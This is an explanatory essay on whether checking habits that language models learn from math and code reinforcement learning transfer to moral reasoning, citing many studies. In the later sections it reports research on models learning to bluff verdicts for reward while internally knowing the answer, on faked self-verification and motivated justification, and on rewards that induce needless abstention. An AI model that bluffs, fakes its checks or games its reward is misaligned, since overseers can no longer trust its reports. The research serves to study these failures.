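# Whether evaluative habits from math and code reinforcement learning transfer to moral questions

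## What a checked answer does to a reasoning trace, and what a moral question lacks

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a computer program can check, mainly in mathematics and programming. Models trained this way, called reasoning models, usually write out their working at length before they answer. In this reasoning trace, or chain of thought, they often test a result, or drop an approach that has failed and try another.

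People also ask these models moral questions, but no program exists to check the answers. It is therefore unclear how the habits learned in math and code training affect moral reasoning. A model that has learned to test its algebra may also test its moral judgments, or it may only appear to test them while arguing for a verdict it had already reached.

### How the reward works

The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released language models. The model gets a question and writes a response. A program, the checker, picks out the final answer, compares it with a reference answer and returns a reward:

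> reward = α if the answer is correct, 0 otherwise

*Tulu 3* set α to 10, but the arithmetic below uses 1. For school mathematics, the checker tests whether the model's final answer exactly matches the answer key. For programming problems, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes using a compiler and a fixed set of test cases to check whether the model's code works.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model R1-Zero by rewarding correct final answers "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself", apart from a second reward for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right tags. R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes switched languages partway through, but they could still earn the full reward.

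A single score of 1 carries little information, since it might come from a question the model always gets right. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a way round this, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). A language model picks its words with some randomness, so it answers the same question differently on different attempts. GRPO collects a group of attempts (R1-Zero made 16 per question) and compares each one with the rest of its group:

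> advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and responses with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and gets it right twice. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right response gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, about −0.58. Rarer successes are reinforced more strongly, so a single right answer in eight would get +2.65. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. The exact figures depend on how the standard deviation is computed, as *OR Else* (2026) points out. Dividing by seven instead of eight would give +1.62 and −0.54 in the first example.

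*DeepSeekMath* gives every token in a response (a token is a word or a piece of one) the same advantage. The words "wait, let me check" therefore get +1.73 in a right response and −0.58 in a wrong one. If the phrase appears in both right responses and two of the six wrong ones, its advantages add up to about +2.3. If it appeared in all eight, they would cancel out. This calculation leaves out much of the real algorithm, but it correctly shows that training favors a phrase to the extent that the phrase is associated with right answers.

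Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that rewarding correct answers favours good reasoning on average, provided that groups are large and correct reasoning reaches the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. In an invented example, 30% of the traces are sound, and sound traces reach the right answer 90% of the time, compared with 10% for faulty ones. The sound traces then average an advantage of about +1.2 and the faulty ones about −0.5, although some faulty traces still collect a reward by luck.

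However, the theorem covers only whether the text of the trace is correct, not whether the model uses it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 40 kinds of puzzle. They then cut its traces short at successive points and measured how much the answer depended on what was removed. On 19 of the 40, the trace mattered less after training than before, and on 18 it ended up mattering very little. The model had in effect settled on its answer before it wrote the trace. Because it could solve those puzzles without the trace, rewarding the answer put no pressure on the trace. On Countdown, a number game that does seem to need the trace, it came to matter more.

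### A check that can fail

In Countdown the player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to reach a target. Take the numbers 4, 6 and 9 and the target 30. A trace might run like this (the example is invented):

> Try 4 × 6 + 9. That gives 24 + 9 = 33. Wait, let me check. The target is 30, so this is 3 too high. Adding the 9 doesn't work. Multiply by it instead: 4 × 9 = 36, and 36 − 6 = 30. That uses 4, 6 and 9 once each. Good.

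In self-verification, the model tests its own result or an earlier step. It does this twice here, when it compares 33 with 30 and when it counts the numbers at the end. In backtracking, the model drops an approach it judges to have failed and tries another, as it does when it gives up on 4 × 6 + 9. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, studied both habits on Countdown and found that models that already have them improve more under RLVR. They add that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that appear in successful attempts, which fits the account above.

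The first attempt failed because 4 × 6 + 9 equals 33, not 30. How promising the expression looked and how confidently the model introduced it made no difference. The model would score 0 if it accepted 33 as close enough, or if it miscalculated 4 × 6 + 9 as 30 and declared the answer correct. The model may make mistakes when it checks its own work, but arithmetic determines whether the answer is right, and the checker scores the final answer on that basis.

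### The same words about an expense claim

Now take a moral question. An office worker notices that a colleague has padded a travel expense claim with $80 of taxi rides that never took place. The colleague has been struggling since a separation and is behind on the rent. Should the worker report it? Here is another invented trace:

> The colleague is having a hard time and could lose their job if reported. The amount is small. I lean towards a private word rather than a report. Wait, let me check that. Is it fair to the employer? Eighty dollars won't hurt the company, and a private word gives the colleague a chance to pay it back. Let me double-check from the side of honesty. Keeping quiet isn't the same as lying. Yes, that holds up. My answer is to talk to them first and not report it.

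The verdict passes both checks in the trace, but the question about fairness could easily have gone the other way. In another trace, the model might write the same "wait, let me check that", ask whether silence is fair to all the staff who file honest claims, conclude that it isn't, and advise reporting. That trace would sound just as careful. Neither trace contains anything like the 33, a result that the model did not choose and cannot argue away.

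Parts of a moral trace can still be wrong. The taxi rides may turn out to have happened, or the worker's contract may require a report that the trace treats as optional. A trace can also contradict itself, for example by calling $80 trivial here but grounds for dismissal when a less sympathetic colleague is involved. Finding such errors can disprove a premise or reveal an inconsistency, but it doesn't settle what the worker ought to do.

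This point about training holds whether or not moral questions have right answers, which philosophers dispute. Suppose there is a fact about whether the worker should report the claim. A checker would still need a way to find that fact without relying on a person's or a model's moral judgment, and nobody has one. In the terms of Wen and colleagues' theorem, no program can identify which of the eight responses are right and award them the +1.73.

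Researchers who want to train models on moral questions need a substitute for the checked answer. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, observe that normative reasoning "lacks rule-based verifiers" and have the model compare its own moral arguments in pairs and judge them. *MoralReason* (2025) rewards a model for deciding as an assigned ethical framework, such as utilitarianism, would. This provides an answer key, but only because somebody stipulated the framework. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?*, start from human-written rubrics, which list points that a good answer to a given dilemma should or shouldn't contain. A small judge model marks each response against the list. Another option, common for conversation and other open-ended questions, is a reward model, which scores whole responses by what it has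 learned of human preferences.

*Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training set-up with both kinds of reward. A program compares each mathematical answer symbolically with the reference and gives it +2.5 if the two are equivalent and −1 if not. For a moral answer, the model being trained is given a list of criteria from the dataset and has to say YES or NO to whether its own answer meets them. If it leans strongly enough towards YES, the answer receives +2.5. The training algorithm treats the two rewards identically, even though the moral one depends on the model's judgment of its own answer rather than on a mathematical fact.

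Checkers in mathematics make mistakes too, but a closer look at the problem exposes them because it has a correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) deals with checkers that reject correct answers and accept incorrect ones. The judge model of Zhang and colleagues, which marks answers to moral dilemmas, learned its marking from OpenAI's GPT-5. It agrees with GPT-5 on 87% of the marks for one set of dilemmas and 69% for a set built around philosophical theories. When the two models disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which of them misjudged the answer.

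### Evaluation and justification

The checks in the invented expense-claim trace above may have had no effect on its verdict. Evaluation here means reasoning whose verdict would have been different if the considerations had come out differently. Justification means reasoning that gathers support for a verdict already settled, and that would have reached the same verdict anyway. Because the difference depends on what would have happened, reading this one trace isn't enough to tell which kind it is.

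To find out, one has to change a detail the trace relied on and ask again. Here the trace relied on the amount being small, so the test is to raise it to $8,000. If the model now recommends a report, the amount was at least partly responsible for its earlier recommendation. If it still recommends a private word, and explains that with so much at stake the colleague deserves a chance to put things right, that looks a lot like justification. The number puzzle passes the same test, because changing the target from 30 to 33 makes 4 × 6 + 9, which failed before, the answer.

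If either of two reasons is enough to support a verdict, removing one should leave the verdict unchanged. An unchanged answer to one altered case therefore doesn't show that the model is justifying rather than evaluating. A verdict can also change when nothing morally relevant has. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues gave their starting model moral scenarios with the two options in both orders, and on the more ambiguous scenarios its verdict flipped in 14.3% of cases. Such a verdict is unsettled, but it isn't responding to moral considerations. A change in verdict counts as evidence of evaluation when it follows a change in the reasons.

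Phrases that sound like checking are weak evidence that a model has checked anything. The annotation rules in *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) count redoing a calculation, testing a result against the problem's conditions and looking for a counterexample as self-verification in mathematics, but not "Let me think again". *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) includes whole traces made of lines such as "But wait, let me check it again" and "Yeah, that confirms it", which don't refer to any problem. Even a proper check may not affect the answer. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) altered the numbers in a model's working to see which steps its answer depended on. In one example, a correct self-verification step followed the corrupted working, but the model didn't use it and gave the wrong answer.

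The reverse also happens. Gandhi and colleagues noticed that late in training their Qwen model stopped writing remarks like "8*35 is 280 which is too high", but still tried one combination after another and stopped when it hit the target.

A model can be right even when its trace only justifies a verdict it was always going to give. Perhaps the worker should speak privately with the colleague first. If so, a model that would have said this whatever its trace turned up has still given good advice, much as a decent person may know at once what to do and struggle afterwards to explain why. Similarly, on some of Yu and colleagues' puzzle tasks, accuracy rose although the trace had become nearly irrelevant. But if the model would have written "that holds up" in any case, reading it should not make anyone more confident in the verdict.

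### Three separate questions

"Do the habits carry over to moral questions?" runs together three questions which need different evidence.

Counting the phrases is enough to show whether they carry over, provided there is a suitable model to compare with. Transfer means that training on one kind of task changes behaviour on another, and a finished reasoning model has usually had other training too. After its training on mathematics and code, for example, *DeepSeek-R1* went through a further stage that included general questions and reward models. If it writes "wait" when reasoning about the expense claim, the mathematics training may or may not be the cause.

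To test whether the checking carries over to moral questions, one has to change a consideration or a step of the trace and see whether the verdict changes with it, rather than just count phrases that suggest checking.

Judging whether a model's moral verdicts improve requires a standard for better verdicts, and every available standard depends partly on human judgment. Training can also improve a model's moral answers in one respect and make them worse in another. After De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues trained their model to win comparisons between its own moral arguments, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 6.6% of the ambiguous cases, down from 14.3%. But its accuracy at picking the moral of a fable, their only test with an agreed right answer, fell from 56.5% to 53.4%.

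## The case that checking and backtracking carry over to moral questions

The hopeful view is that training on math and code teaches a model to doubt its own work, and that the model goes on doubting when the subject changes. As an argument, it needs four premises:

1. Checking and backtracking are general habits. A model can have them without knowing the right answers in a given subject.
2. RLVR strengthens these habits, and perhaps also a wider habit of arguing with oneself.
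3. A moral question brings the habits out, as a math problem does.
4. Some parts of a moral question can fail a check.

If all four premises hold, a model trained on math and code will also check its moral reasoning, and some of those checks will change its verdict. Gandhi and colleagues supply the main evidence for the first premise. Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) supply the main evidence for the second in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*. Neither group writes about morality or argues for the whole conclusion.

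### Learning from wrong solutions

Gandhi and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on the Countdown number game for 250 steps each, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a bonus of 0.1 for correct formatting. They started with similarly poor scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% correct and Llama at about 30%.

To find out why, the researchers had another model, GPT-4o-mini, count four behaviors in the traces. Besides verification and backtracking, it counted subgoal setting, where the model splits the problem into smaller ones, and backward chaining, where it works back from the target (to reach 30 using a 6, it looks for a 36 or a 5). Before training, Qwen showed far more of all four than Llama did, and its verification and backtracking increased as its scores rose. Llama showed little of any of them throughout.

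The researchers then trained Llama on 1,000 Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to demonstrate the habits Llama lacked. After reinforcement learning, Llama this time matched Qwen. Longer traces alone don't explain the gain, because Llama stayed at around 30–35% when it was first trained on traces that were empty or full of placeholder tokens.

One practice set contained the same behaviors, but every solution in it ended in a wrong answer. Llama did as well after practicing on these solutions as after practicing on correct ones. It can hardly have learned from them how to reach the target, so it probably picked up the pattern of trying something, comparing the result and trying again. This is good evidence that a model can acquire the habit without seeing correct answers.

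This result is weaker evidence that the habit doesn't depend on the subject. The wrong solutions were still Countdown solutions, and the gain appeared during further training on Countdown, where the reward could discourage useless checks.

Because practice on Countdown might not generalize, Gandhi and colleagues also tried OpenWebMath, a more varied collection of mathematical web pages. They used it to build two sets of texts, each 8.3 million tokens long, one rich in the four behaviors and the other with few of them. After further pretraining on the rich set, Llama again learned Countdown about as well as Qwen, while the other set helped little. The habits therefore carried over from general mathematical writing to a number game, which is a much smaller step than from mathematics to a moral question about a colleague's padded expense claim.

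When Llama had practiced all four habits together, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking, while subgoal setting and backward chaining faded. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that which habits a reward strengthens probably depends heavily on the task. Their broader principle is that a model needs certain habits at the start to improve by reinforcement learning. They believe this will extend to other domains, and name coding, game play and creative writing as questions for later work. But the principle could hold in every domain even if a habit learned in one never showed up in another.

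### Arguing with oneself

If math training strengthened only the habit of comparing a result with a target, it would help little with the expense claim, which has no target. Kim and colleagues describe a broader habit, which they call a "society of thought". They argue that reasoning models work through a problem somewhat as a group of people would, with one voice proposing and another objecting. That habit would be more useful to carry over to moral questions, which often need someone to argue the other side.

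The researchers collected traces on 8,262 problems in mathematics, science, logic and instruction following. Gemini 2.5 Pro counted how often each trace contained a question followed by an answer, a shift of viewpoint, a conflict between viewpoints or a reconciliation of them. The researchers then compared each reasoning model with a conventional model from the same family, controlling for trace length. Question-and-answer sequences were 35 percentage points more common in DeepSeek-R1 than in DeepSeek-V3, shifts of viewpoint 21 points and reconciliation 19 points. Conflict between viewpoints, the behavior that most resembles a real objection, was only 1 point more common in DeepSeek-R1, which could easily be chance, but it was 29 points more common in QwQ-32B than in Qwen-2.5-32B.

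To isolate the effect of the reward, Kim and colleagues also trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Countdown with reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct answers and correct format. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 58%. Self-questioning and conflict between viewpoints also increased, although neither was directly rewarded, but reconciliation between viewpoints hardly increased.

That pattern makes sense for a number puzzle, where the model can discard 4 × 6 + 9 when it misses the target, without reconciling it with anything. In the expense claim, however, fairness to the employer still matters after the worker decides to be kind to the colleague, and a good answer has to account for both. Training on puzzles may therefore strengthen the habit of eliminating options much more than the habit of weighing them. DeepSeek-R1 does reconcile viewpoints more often than DeepSeek-V3, but its training went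 well beyond puzzles.

Two further experiments suggest that the back-and-forth contributes to accuracy. In one, Kim and colleagues trained Qwen on correct solutions to the same Countdown problems, written either as conversations between several characters or as monologues. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the model trained on conversations reached about 38% accuracy, and the model trained on monologues reached about 28%. In the other, they took a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and amplified a single feature that responds to expressions of surprise such as "Oh!". Accuracy on Countdown rose from 27.1% to 54.8%, and the traces each contained several more verification steps. Surprise and checking seem to be linked in this model, at least on Countdown.

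Only one of their training experiments tested whether the benefit reaches beyond arithmetic. Models that had practiced on Countdown conversations were then trained by reinforcement learning to sort 23,299 political claims into true, half true and false. At first they improved faster than models that had skipped the practice. However, no model in this comparison had practiced on monologues, so the head start may have come from practicing on any solutions by GPT-4.1, the stronger model that wrote the conversations. The models' answers were also scored throughout against published ratings from the fact-checking organization PolitiFact. The result therefore shows faster learning on a second task with checked answers, but not what happens on questions that nobody can check. Finding that out would take an experiment that trains on math and tests on something else.

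### Habits that need the right prompt

The main objection to the third premise is that a model that learned to check itself on puzzles may do so only when the prompt looks like a puzzle. Similarly, someone who checks every invoice at work may sign a phone contract without reading it, because the contract doesn't feel like work. This objection would hold even if the first two premises were certain.

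Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for the objection in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*. They listed 28 elements of reasoning, including verification and backtracking, and had GPT-4.1 look for them in about 192,000 traces from 18 models and in 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud. Both people and models were given thirty of the problems, including one about a friend who takes a day or two to answer texts but is warm in person. On these thirty, verification scored 0.67 for the models and 0.41 for the people, on a scale from 0 to 2 adjusted for length. But as problems became less clearly defined, the models' traces showed less monitoring of their own reasoning, while the human transcripts showed more.

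These comparisons are between kinds of problem, so they don't show what a model was like before its math training. Few of the problems are moral. Most of the study's dilemmas began as biomedical and geopolitical claims, which the researchers rewrote as questions.

The same study offers defenders of the third premise some support. Li and colleagues told models to approach dilemmas by identifying the competing positions, listing possible resolutions and then tracing where each one leads. The strongest models gained 18.8 percentage points in accuracy, which suggests that the prompt brought out abilities they already had but weren't using. But a GPT-4.1 judge measured accuracy by comparing each answer with a reference answer that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written, so the gain may partly reflect a closer resemblance to Claude. Weaker models lost accuracy with the same kind of guidance. And if a model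 checks its moral reasoning only when someone tells it how, the habit hasn't carried over by itself.

There is also some evidence that the prompt needn't look like mathematics. Kim and colleagues counted an average of 4.57 conflicts between viewpoints per DeepSeek-R1 trace on a set of questions about causal judgment, compared with 4.13 on hard geometry problems. Difficulty seems to matter more than subject, since simple logic exercises produced very few conflicts. The expense claim may not be difficult for the model, though, which could easily treat it as a request for friendly advice.

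### What can fail a check in the expense claim

Even an open-ended task can have conditions that a model can check. In one trace that Kim and colleagues reproduce, DeepSeek-R1 was asked to rewrite the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire." The task has no single correct answer, but the model rejected one draft because the word "deep-seated" added an idea that was not in the original, which broke a condition of the task.

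The expense claim has similar conditions. The advice in the invented trace was to speak to the colleague privately, partly to protect their job and partly to let them repay the money.

First, the risk to the job is the model's own assumption. The question mentions a separation and overdue rent, but not what this company does to people who pad their claims. In Countdown, the model can check that it has used 4, 6 and 9 once each. Here, it can similarly compare its assumptions with what the question states. It would then have to treat dismissal as a guess and consider what follows if the usual penalty is a warning. The check can't establish the actual penalty, but it can stop the model from basing its verdict on a fact it wasn't given.

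The model can next check the consequences of its plan. Suppose the company has already paid out the $80. The colleague can't hand it back without explaining to someone in accounts what it is for, so either the money isn't repaid or the employer finds out. The plan to settle things quietly and still get the money repaid doesn't work as it stands. A model that found this problem could backtrack and suggest having the conversation but asking the colleague to correct the claim by Friday. This is about as close as the case comes to the 33 in the number puzzle, but it is still not very close, because the outcome depends on what people do. A model biased toward its first answer can predict that the colleague will find some discreet way to repay the money, and no calculation will contradict that prediction.

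Comparing like cases is a stricter test. Suppose the model advises a private word with the colleague about the false expenses, but would advise reporting the colleague for taking $80 from the petty cash box. It is then committed to three claims that can't all be true: that the worker shouldn't report the false expenses, that the worker should report the theft, and that there is no morally relevant difference between them. The model has to give up one of these, but logic doesn't determine which. It could change its advice about the expenses or about the cash box, or it could find a difference, such as the suspicion that missing cash casts on everyone else in the office. That may well be a good reason to treat the cases differently. But a fluent model can nearly always come up with some difference, and no checker will mark it wrong for choosing a weak one.

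Finally, one can keep the $80, the separation and the rent the same but make the colleague someone the worker dislikes. If the model now advises reporting the colleague, the hardship it cited can't have been enough to decide the first verdict. A program could run this test by rewriting the question and comparing the two answers. Within a single trace, though, the model can only imagine the other case and guess what it would have advised.

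The swap test is also easy to pass for bad reasons, since a model will pass every time if it always advises reporting or never does. Some swaps also change the moral situation. If the worker becomes the colleague's manager, reporting false claims may be part of the job, and a different verdict would be appropriate. Deciding which swaps should leave the verdict unchanged takes moral judgment, so the test relies partly on the ability it is supposed to check.

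### A strong version and a modest one

Suppose the model has made all these checks and the results are clear: the taxi rides never happened, the penalty is a warning, the colleague would correct the claim if asked, the worker has no contractual duty to report, and the advice is the same whoever is involved. The worker may still wonder whether fairness to the employer, and to staff who file honest claims, outweighs kindness to someone in trouble.

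In the strong version of the hopeful view, the whole habit transfers. The model will examine this last question as openly as it examines a sum, and will abandon its first answer if the case against it is better. In the modest version, the habit transfers only to the parts that can fail a check, so the model should invent fewer facts, propose fewer unworkable plans and contradict itself less often. This version leaves open whether the model weighs moral considerations any differently.

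A defender of the strong version could point out that mathematics involves more than mechanical checking. A model often drops an approach because it looks unpromising, before it has any result to compare with the target. Noticing that a moral argument looks weak seems to be a similar skill. But the reward in mathematics corrects the model's judgment of which approaches are promising, while math and code training provides no such correction when a model gives up on a good moral argument too soon.

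The modest version needs much less transfer, because checking an assumption against the question, or one statement against another, is close to what RLVR already rewards. The habit still has to appear without a puzzle to prompt it, and on this point the findings of Li and colleagues count against both versions. The habit could also mislead readers, because if a trace contains careful checks of the penalty, the repayment and the petty cash comparison, its final judgment between fairness and kindness will look just as careful, even if the model never evaluated the opposite decision.

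Researchers could distinguish the modest and strong versions by testing one model before and after math and code training on two kinds of moral case. Some case descriptions would contain a factual error that matters to the verdict. In the others, the facts would be complete and agreed, and only the strength of the competing considerations would vary. If the trained model caught more of the errors but its verdicts followed the considerations no more closely than before, the modest version would be right and the strong one wrong.

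## The case that moral reasoning gives way to justification

On the opposing view, a model trained on math and code may still check itself on moral questions, but the checks are ineffective there. A check is useful only to the extent that it can reject an answer, and on this view a model's moral checks almost never reject one. The model keeps its initial verdict, and its reasoning trace makes that verdict look tested.

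### What a passed check is worth

Suppose a model reaches 1,000 verdicts and 600 of them are sound, so it should be 60% confident in any one of them. (A moral verdict is sound here if the relevant considerations support it on balance. All the numbers are invented.) The model runs a good arithmetic check, which passes 98% of sound answers and 5% of unsound ones. Then 588 of the 600 sound answers and 20 of the 400 unsound ones pass, and the model can be about 97% confident in an answer that passed.

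Now replace the arithmetic with a re-reading of a moral argument that passes nearly everything, 95% of sound verdicts and 90% of unsound ones. This time 570 sound verdicts and 360 unsound ones pass, and confidence in a verdict that passed should be only about 61%. The general rule is:

> odds after passing = odds before × (chance that a sound verdict passes / chance that an unsound verdict passes)

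The initial odds are 600 to 400, or 1.5. The arithmetic check multiplies them by 19.6, and the moral re-reading by about 1.06.

A model that trusts re-reading a moral argument as much as it learned to trust checking arithmetic will be 97% confident when it should be 61% confident. Three re-readings would raise the justified confidence to only 64% even if they were independent, and they aren't, because the same model reads the same argument each time. Being stricter doesn't help if the model is equally strict with sound and unsound verdicts. If it rejected nine in ten of each, its checks wouldn't help it tell them apart, so frequent backtracking in a moral trace isn't by itself a good sign.

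Why would a moral re-reading pass so many unsound verdicts? In the invented trace about the expense claim, the model asked about fairness to the employer, found one reason on its side and moved on. But a dilemma has reasons on both sides, or it wouldn't be a dilemma, so a check that only asks for a supporting reason will pass either verdict. *When Verification Fails* (2026), which deals with scientific claims, suggests that models get little practice at anything stricter. It argues that most training tasks reward finding any supporting evidence, and that models therefore lack training in confirming that every condition holds. (Countdown is an exception, since an expression has to use the right numbers and also hit the target.)

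The argument depends heavily on 0.90, which is an invented figure. The true figure is presumably lower for the facts and comparisons within a moral question that can be checked and found wrong, so the view applies to the weighing that remains once those are settled.

### A verdict that needs no working

A model could be overconfident without engaging in justification, because it could weigh the considerations fairly and merely overrate how well it had done so. The view therefore also includes a claim about where the first verdict comes from.

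On Countdown, a small model usually has no answer until it has tried some combinations. For the expense claim, though, pretraining on human writing has exposed the model to many stories about colleagues and small dishonesties, and preference training has favored the kind of advice that people like. The model could say "talk to them first" without writing any trace, just as Yu and colleagues' model could solve some puzzles without its trace. If the model already has a verdict, the easiest text to write next is text that agrees with it. Training may also bias a model toward one verdict. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found that motivated reasoning grew as they trained models toward goals that conflicted with later instructions.

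An immediate verdict can still be open to revision. An experienced doctor often has a diagnosis in mind before the patient has finished talking, but drops it if a blood test contradicts it. The test can overturn the diagnosis because the doctor doesn't choose its result. So this step of the argument depends on the earlier one, because an early verdict turns reasoning into justification only if nothing that comes afterwards can change the verdict.

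### Rewards that favor an answer over no answer

Training with a checker (RLVR) may make things worse by teaching the model to commit to an answer even when it is unsure. "I don't know" always earns 0, while a guess with a one-in-twenty chance of being right earns 0.05 on average. If seven of eight attempts at a problem end in "I don't know" and the eighth is a lucky guess, the guess gets an advantage of +2.65 and each "I don't know" gets −0.38.

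In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) quote a trace from a model they trained with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward. It ends, "Given the time constraints, I'll guess 1." They then trained models with a partial reward for "I don't know". On problems from the AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered right answers by 3.1 percentage points. The comparison somewhat overstates the method's benefit, since the 79.1% comes from a setting whose prompt told the model always to attempt an answer. Still, the model must have been able to detect that it was struggling on most of the problems it got wrong, and the right-or-wrong reward gave it no incentive to say so.

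*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models decline to give a definite answer to questions that don't have one. It combines 20 datasets and uses a smaller model to judge whether each response counts as declining. In the Tulu 3 family, whose developers released a model from each training stage, abstention got worse at the RLVR stage. Two reasoning models also abstained 24% less on average than the conventional models they were built from. Their traces often expressed doubt, but their final answers were still definite, which is close to what the justification view predicts.

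One of the 20 datasets consists of moral dilemmas, and a model should abstain when the right choice is ambiguous. However, the 24% is an average over all kinds of questions, most of which have nothing to do with morality. Someone who asks what to do about a colleague's expenses may also get more help from advice than from a refusal to judge, although advice with an honest caveat would count as abstention here.

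Researchers also dispute how ordinary right-or-wrong rewards affect a model's confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that they worsen calibration, the match between how confident a model says it is and how often it is right. It proposes subtracting a penalty equal to the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A model that claims 97% confidence when 61% is warranted would lose about 0.37 on average, against 0.24 if it claimed 61%. But *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that a correctness-only reward doesn't depend on stated confidence, so in theory it pushes confidence neither up nor down.

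These findings are compatible. If a model's stated confidence drifts for some other reason, a reward that doesn't depend on that confidence won't correct it. The reward does favor answering over not answering, but this is a weaker criticism than saying it teaches overconfidence. The remedy requires knowing whether the answer was right, so it can't be applied directly to moral verdicts.

### A reward for a verdict that no test can confirm

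*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a reward that is closer to the moral case, because the model can earn it for a verdict that no checker has confirmed. The model sees a short Python function and must say whether it is correct or buggy. If it says "buggy", it must supply an input on which the function fails, which a program can test. It can say "correct" without support, since tests can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right. The reward is r for a working counterexample and b for every "correct", including a "correct" about a buggy function, which the paper calls a bluff.

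On a buggy program, the bluff always earns b. Looking for the bug earns r only when the counterexample works, which happens with probability p, so it earns pr on average. The simplest prediction is that the model stays honest if pr is greater than b and learns to bluff if pr is less. For one coding model, p was 0.735 and b was 0.3, which puts the threshold at r = 0.41. When r was 0.388, just below the threshold, the model went from recognizing 66% of unseen buggy programs to recognizing none within 20 training steps. It was still calling all of them correct at step 100.

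Bottman and Oblomkov tried seven combinations of model and task, which also included logic puzzles and grade-school math. No run above the threshold ended in that kind of collapse, and some runs slightly below it recovered. To find out why, they used the logic puzzles to compare the checker with a lottery that rewarded the honest verdict at random, with the same average reward at the start. At 5% below the threshold, honesty in all four checker runs fell and then recovered to between 68% and 85%, while all four lottery runs ended at 1% or less. The checker rewarded only valid work, so the model's work improved until honesty earned more reward than bluffing, whereas the lottery gave the model no incentive to improve.

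The models that learned to bluff on the logic puzzles still represented which verdict was right. Before the training, the researchers had fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activations to predict the right verdict. Ten models collapsed into giving the same answer to both kinds of puzzle, but the classifier still ranked the two kinds correctly between 92% and 99% of the time.

Applying this to moral questions is an extrapolation from models of at most 3.8 billion parameters, trained for 200 steps or fewer, and Bottman and Oblomkov say that open-ended tasks are untested. The argument for applying it is that no program can confirm a moral counterexample, so any reward for a moral verdict rewards something unconfirmed. If a reward model's scores don't track whether the reasoning is sound, they work a bit like the lottery and give the model no incentive to reason better.

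Two of their own results also limit how far they support the justification view. When the reward on the logic puzzles went only to verdicts with valid proof, the models stayed at least 90% honest throughout. Ordinary RLVR on math is much more like that reward than like the one that taught bluffing, so the problem is rewarding unconfirmed verdicts, not training with a checker. Rewards can also make a model too cautious. In the math experiment, "I don't know" was the safe option, and when the penalty for wrong answers was too high, the model learned to claim ignorance about problems it could solve. A badly designed reward for moral answers might similarly produce a model that says "it depends on your values" to everything.

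### Mathematics has no checker at answer time either

The justification view so far rests on the lack of a program to check moral answers, which is also its weak point. A program grades a reasoning model's math answers during training, but no program grades its answer when someone later asks it a new math problem. If the lack of a checker were enough to turn checking into justification, the model's own checks on new math problems would also only justify its answers.

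*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that small models trained to verify their own solutions became much more accurate at it, and could also judge solutions written by a different model. A model can evidently apply what it learned in training without an external checker. The view that moral reasoning gives way to justification therefore needs a further claim, that the learned check becomes less reliable on moral questions. That claim is empirical, and the lack of a checker for moral questions isn't enough to establish it.

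There is some reason to expect moral reasoning to give way to justification. Even after training, a model can check arithmetic against a fixed result, but it has less to check a moral answer against. Even within science, how well a model checks its work seems to depend a great deal on the subject. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that verification isn't a single ability and depends on how easy and complete the check is. When a model could check a DNA sequence against its complement position by position, a correct rejection influenced what it did next more than in harder tasks. On electrical resistor networks, models made systematic checking errors despite lengthy reasoning.

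The same study also contains some evidence for the other side. On a task about reading frames in DNA, the models almost never produced a right answer, yet several could tell valid candidates from invalid ones. If models can sometimes judge what they can't produce, they might recognize a poor moral argument even when they have no procedure for constructing a good one, though every task in the study has a correct answer.

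Counting words such as "recheck" in reasoning traces on moral questions wouldn't settle whether moral reasoning gives way to justification. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning on a single problem, and the frequency of such words then depended on both the training problem and the subject area.

Arora and colleagues offer more relevant evidence against the view that habits learned in math fail outside it. They trained a model on math alone, with partial reward for answering "I don't know", and then tested it on AbstentionBench, which includes moral dilemmas. Its average F1 score, which combines how many unanswerable questions it declined with how rarely it declined the others, rose from 0.472 to 0.677 as the prompt asked for more caution. A conventional model of similar size scored 0.590. So the habit of recognizing when not to answer had some effect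 outside math.

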